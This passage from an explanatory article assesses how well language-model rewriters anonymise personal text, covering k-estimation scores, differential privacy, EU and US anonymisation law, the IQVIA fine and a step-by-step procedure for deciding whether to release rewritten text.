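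A more detailed prompt can protect privacy less. In the two single-rewrite rows, the prompt that listed what to change and what to preserve left about twice as many people identifiable as the short one. The model seems to have followed the instructions about what to preserve better than those about what to change.

Gemini identified no one in 53 attempts, but its true success rate could still be about 5.5%, and GPT-5.4-mini named six people from the same texts. The separate counts also don't show how many different people the attackers identified in total, which could be anywhere from six to ten for that version of AURA. The researchers don't claim that the results will hold against future models.

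### Estimating how many people still fit

*Beyond Direct Identifiers*, by Li and colleagues at Columbia University, scores rewriters partly on an estimate of how many people could have written a text, which AURA does not make. The paper adapts BRANCH, a 2025 method that picks out the details for which population statistics plausibly exist. A language model orders these details and decides which of the others each one depends on. It then answers a question about each, such as "What share of 34-year-old nurses are pregnant?", and software multiplies the population by these shares.

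The table extends the earlier calculation for the nurse to the rewrite "Which antibiotics are safe for a pregnant adult with a penicillin allergy who has a sinus infection?" It assumes the reader knows the nurse is in the United States. All the population figures and shares are invented.

| Detail | Original: share | Original: people left | Rewrite: share | Rewrite: people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
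| Starting group | Nurses at Larkfield | 1,500 | American adults | 260,000,000 |
| Aged 34 | 4% | 60 | Removed | 260,000,000 |
| Pregnant | 5% | 3 | 1% | 2,600,000 |
| Penicillin allergy | 10% | 0.3 | 10% | 260,000 |
| Sinus infection now | 2% | 0.006 | 2% | 5,200 |

The original almost certainly fits only her, while the rewrite fits about 5,200 people. The share for pregnancy differs between the columns because pregnancy is more common among 34-year-old nurses than among all adults, who include men and the elderly. Using 1% in both columns would make the estimate for the original a fifth of what it should be.

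To save money, Li and colleagues treat some details as independent of one another. They say this often makes k too low, which is the safer error. But it can make k too high when two details seldom occur together. If one nurse in ten is a man and the model uses the general population's figure of one in two, its estimate of k for a male nurse will be five times too high.

A more serious gap is that there are no statistics for some details. No census counts people who have swum across a lake dressed as a lobster, so the calculation would probably leave that detail out. When the software can't estimate a starting population, it assumes 400 million English speakers. A sentence that one web search could trace to its writer might therefore get the best possible score.

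The score itself is

log k ÷ log 400,000,000

A k of 1,000 scores 0.35, a k of 100,000 scores 0.58, and the nurse's rewrite scores 0.43. Dividing k by 400 million without the logarithms would give 0.0000025 and 0.00025 for the first two, which are too close together to guide a search. A drawback of the logarithm is that raising k from 40 million to 400 million adds as much to the score as raising it from 1 to 10, although only the increase from 1 to 10 makes much difference to the writer. Capping k at, say, 100,000 would stop the rewriter from removing useful details for anonymity that nobody needs.

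Li and colleagues did not train a model on this score. They used it to search for better prompts for PAPILLON, the system in which a local model rewrites requests for a remote one. The search used 166 real requests in which people disclosed things about themselves. It rewarded the quality of the reply, a well-formed prompt and a high k, but the researchers left leakage of listed private details out of the objective and measured it only afterwards. These are the results on a separate set of requests, on scales from 0 to 100:

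| Local model | Quality: before, after | Leakage: before, after | k score: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3, 48.1 | 44.5, 33.3 | 72.5, 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2, 67.4 | 29.1, 11.0 | 94.7, 95.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7, 82.8 | 24.9, 35.8 | 96.0, 94.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 26.9, 45.6 | 55.0, 62.1 | 93.9, 94.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47.5, 64.8 | 54.4, 63.0 | 95.5, 94.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4, 79.7 | 35.1, 66.5 | 93.7, 89.4 |

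Leakage fell by more than half for Llama-3.2-3B but rose for four of the six models. Most k scores started near the maximum, so they could hardly affect the search, and quality probably drove it. The researchers report no search without the k term, so we can't tell whether the term helped Llama-3.2-3B.

The last row shows why k can't replace a check for leaks. After the search, two thirds of the listed private details reached the remote model, yet the score of 89.4 corresponds to a k of about 49 million. The estimate evidently left out many of the leaked names and other details. Li and colleagues suggest including both measures in future searches, which seems right.

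### What differential privacy guarantees

Tests with an attacker show only what that attacker could do. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever an attacker knows. It applies to a randomised procedure M that turns data into an output. For any two collections D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outputs S,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

If ε is 0.1, no output can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with the nurse's data as without it. Anyone who sees the output therefore learns almost nothing that depends on her having taken part. This works well for statistics about thousands of people. Developers can also train a text generator this way on a large collection and publish its output.

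A single rewrite draws on only one person's message, so a differential privacy guarantee would have to compare the nurse's message with any other message she might have sent. With a small ε, her rewrite would have to be almost as likely if she had asked for a poem about her cat. It could therefore keep almost nothing about antibiotics.

Some methods therefore protect each token separately. DP-MLM, which the AURA team tested, uses a language model to replace tokens at random and applies ε to each one. At an ε of 10, a replacement can be up to 22,000 times as likely for one original word as for another. The ε values also add up across tokens. If each word is one token, the nurse's 23-word message has a total ε of 230, which guarantees practically no privacy for the message as a whole.

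Even so, an ε of 10 made the interviews useless. The attackers named nobody, but the judge recovered none of the 4,758 pairs. At an ε of 140, the attackers named four to ten of the 53 speakers and the judge recovered 59.3% of the pairs. AURA with Qwen3.5-35B did better on both counts. Li and colleagues tested only one method of this kind, and others may keep more of the meaning. But differential privacy limits how much a rewrite can depend on the particular message, and a rewrite needs that dependence to be useful.

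### When a text counts as anonymous in law

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not cover anonymous information, which it defines as information that nobody can use to identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, an attacker identifies someone by distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without learning their name. The chance of this happening must be insignificant in reality, though not necessarily zero.

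The assessment has to consider cost, time, other available information and foreseeable technology. Possible attackers include colleagues, neighbours, journalists and criminals. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would bother to attack, and it doesn't treat a promise in a contract as the same as a legal ban. It expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of attacks further. Lermen and colleagues reported a cost of only a few dollars per profile, so cost is already a weak defence.

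The draft sets three criteria:

- No combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- Nobody can link a person's record to other data about them.
- Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person that depends on that person's data. (One way to check is to repeat the inference with their record left out, much as in differential privacy.)

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous, but if it fails one, further analysis is needed to determine whether it may still be anonymous. Almost any long personal account contains a unique combination of details, so a publisher of interviews should expect to need that analysis.

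A low average rate of identification is not enough, because an attack can count even if it succeeds against only one person in a collection, provided the attacker has reason to trust the result. The EDPB's example of an attack that doesn't count is someone who infers many salaries, gets one right and can't tell which. Agents that search the web often can tell which of their guesses are right, since most of the confident guesses in *AGENTDOXX* were correct. On this reading, a collection in which an agent confidently and correctly names seven of 53 people is not anonymous.

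Whether a text counts as anonymous can also depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, an EU agency had passed comments to a consulting firm with codes in place of names. The EU's Court of Justice held that such data can be personal for the sender but anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The agency still had to tell the commenters who would receive their comments, because the data was personal when the agency collected it.

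The ruling is of limited help to a hospital that rewrites patients' letters, keeps the originals and sends the rewrites to a remote model. If the company that runs the model only processes the rewrites on the hospital's behalf, the EDPB says the hospital's point of view determines whether they are personal data. The hospital can match each rewrite to a patient, so the rewrites are personal data for the company too. An independent research institute that received the same rewrites could judge from its own position.

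The EU has been considering changes to this part of the law in a package called the Digital Omnibus. On 21 October, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position for talks with the European Parliament and the Commission in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymization. The Council's proposals have not been adopted.

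*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes two routes for de-identifying data under the American health privacy law HIPAA. Under the first, called safe harbour, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, email addresses and dates more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. A rural clinic with the only local case of a rare disease would fail that condition even after removing all 18. Under the second route, a statistical expert documents that the risk of re-identification is very small.

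Safe harbour is close to a type-based rule. It would allow "34-year-old", "nurse" and "pregnant" to stay, since none of them is on its list of identifiers to remove. Its condition about knowledge also gives hospitals a reason not to test their text with a search agent, because they may learn that someone is identifiable. Expert determination fits rewritten text better, and the expert could use the results of such a test as evidence.

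### The IQVIA case

An Italian decision shows how a regulator applies the European test. On 23 September 2026, Italy's data protection authority fined IQVIA, a health data company, €7 million over a database with records of about one million patients of 800 family doctors. The EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* summarises the reasons. IQVIA had called the data anonymous, but each patient had a permanent code that linked years of diagnoses, prescriptions and tests with the patient's sex, year of birth and location. The authority found that someone could single out patients from this combination and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means.

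IQVIA had commissioned a k-anonymity assessment and considered the resulting risk score low. Hennis (2026) reports in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* that the authority objected that k-anonymity covers only some attributes and can leave people exposed on the rest. An estimate of k from free text has the same weakness whenever it ignores a detail.

The permanent code has a parallel in the local rewriter, because the account name ties all of a user's rewritten requests together.

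The clearest failure was that doctors had typed identifying details into free-text fields, and the software that extracted the records did not remove them. The database directly identified about 3,370 patients and contained health information on about 3,080 of them.

IQVIA also couldn't rely on *EDPS v SRB* by presenting itself as only a recipient of the data. Hennis notes that IQVIA had chosen and paid for the extraction software and owned the database, so the authority held it responsible from the moment of collection. The company can still challenge the decision in court, according to *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026). The French regulator had already fined another IQVIA subsidiary €5 million in May, according to *Health data* (CNIL, 2026).

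### A procedure for deciding

None of these laws sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so whoever releases a text has to choose a limit and defend it. The following procedure works for a publisher or the developer of a local rewriter.

1. **Describe the attacker.** Write down who will receive the text, what else they hold and whom they could pass it to. For a remote model, that includes the user's account and earlier requests. For a public collection, it includes strangers with search agents and colleagues who already know part of the story.
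2. **Set the limits before testing.** Decide how many correct identifications would stop the release and how much utility the task can lose. If the publisher intends to call a collection anonymous under the GDPR, one confident and correct identification should be enough to stop it.
3. **Measure the risk.** Run several strong attackers on both the originals and the rewrites, and give them everything that each person has disclosed, not one message at a time. Report the number of different people they name between them, along with the upper limit that the sample size allows. If a judge did the counting, correct for its errors.
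4. **Measure the utility lost.** Use the task the text is for, and compare the result with the safest alternative. For the nurse, that is an answer from her local model alone. For a set of interviews, it might be a summary with no individual transcripts.
5. **Release, revise or withhold.** If an attacker names seven of 53 speakers, the publisher can rewrite those seven further or leave them out. The other 46 have only escaped the attackers used so far, so the final check needs a new one. If the text fails again, the publisher can restrict access to approved researchers, but should then treat it as personal data.
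6. **Set a date for the next test.** Test again when a much stronger model appears, when new information about the people becomes public, after a data breach, and whenever the rewriter or the remote model changes. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment and a margin of safety. Published text needs the larger margin, because nobody can recall it.
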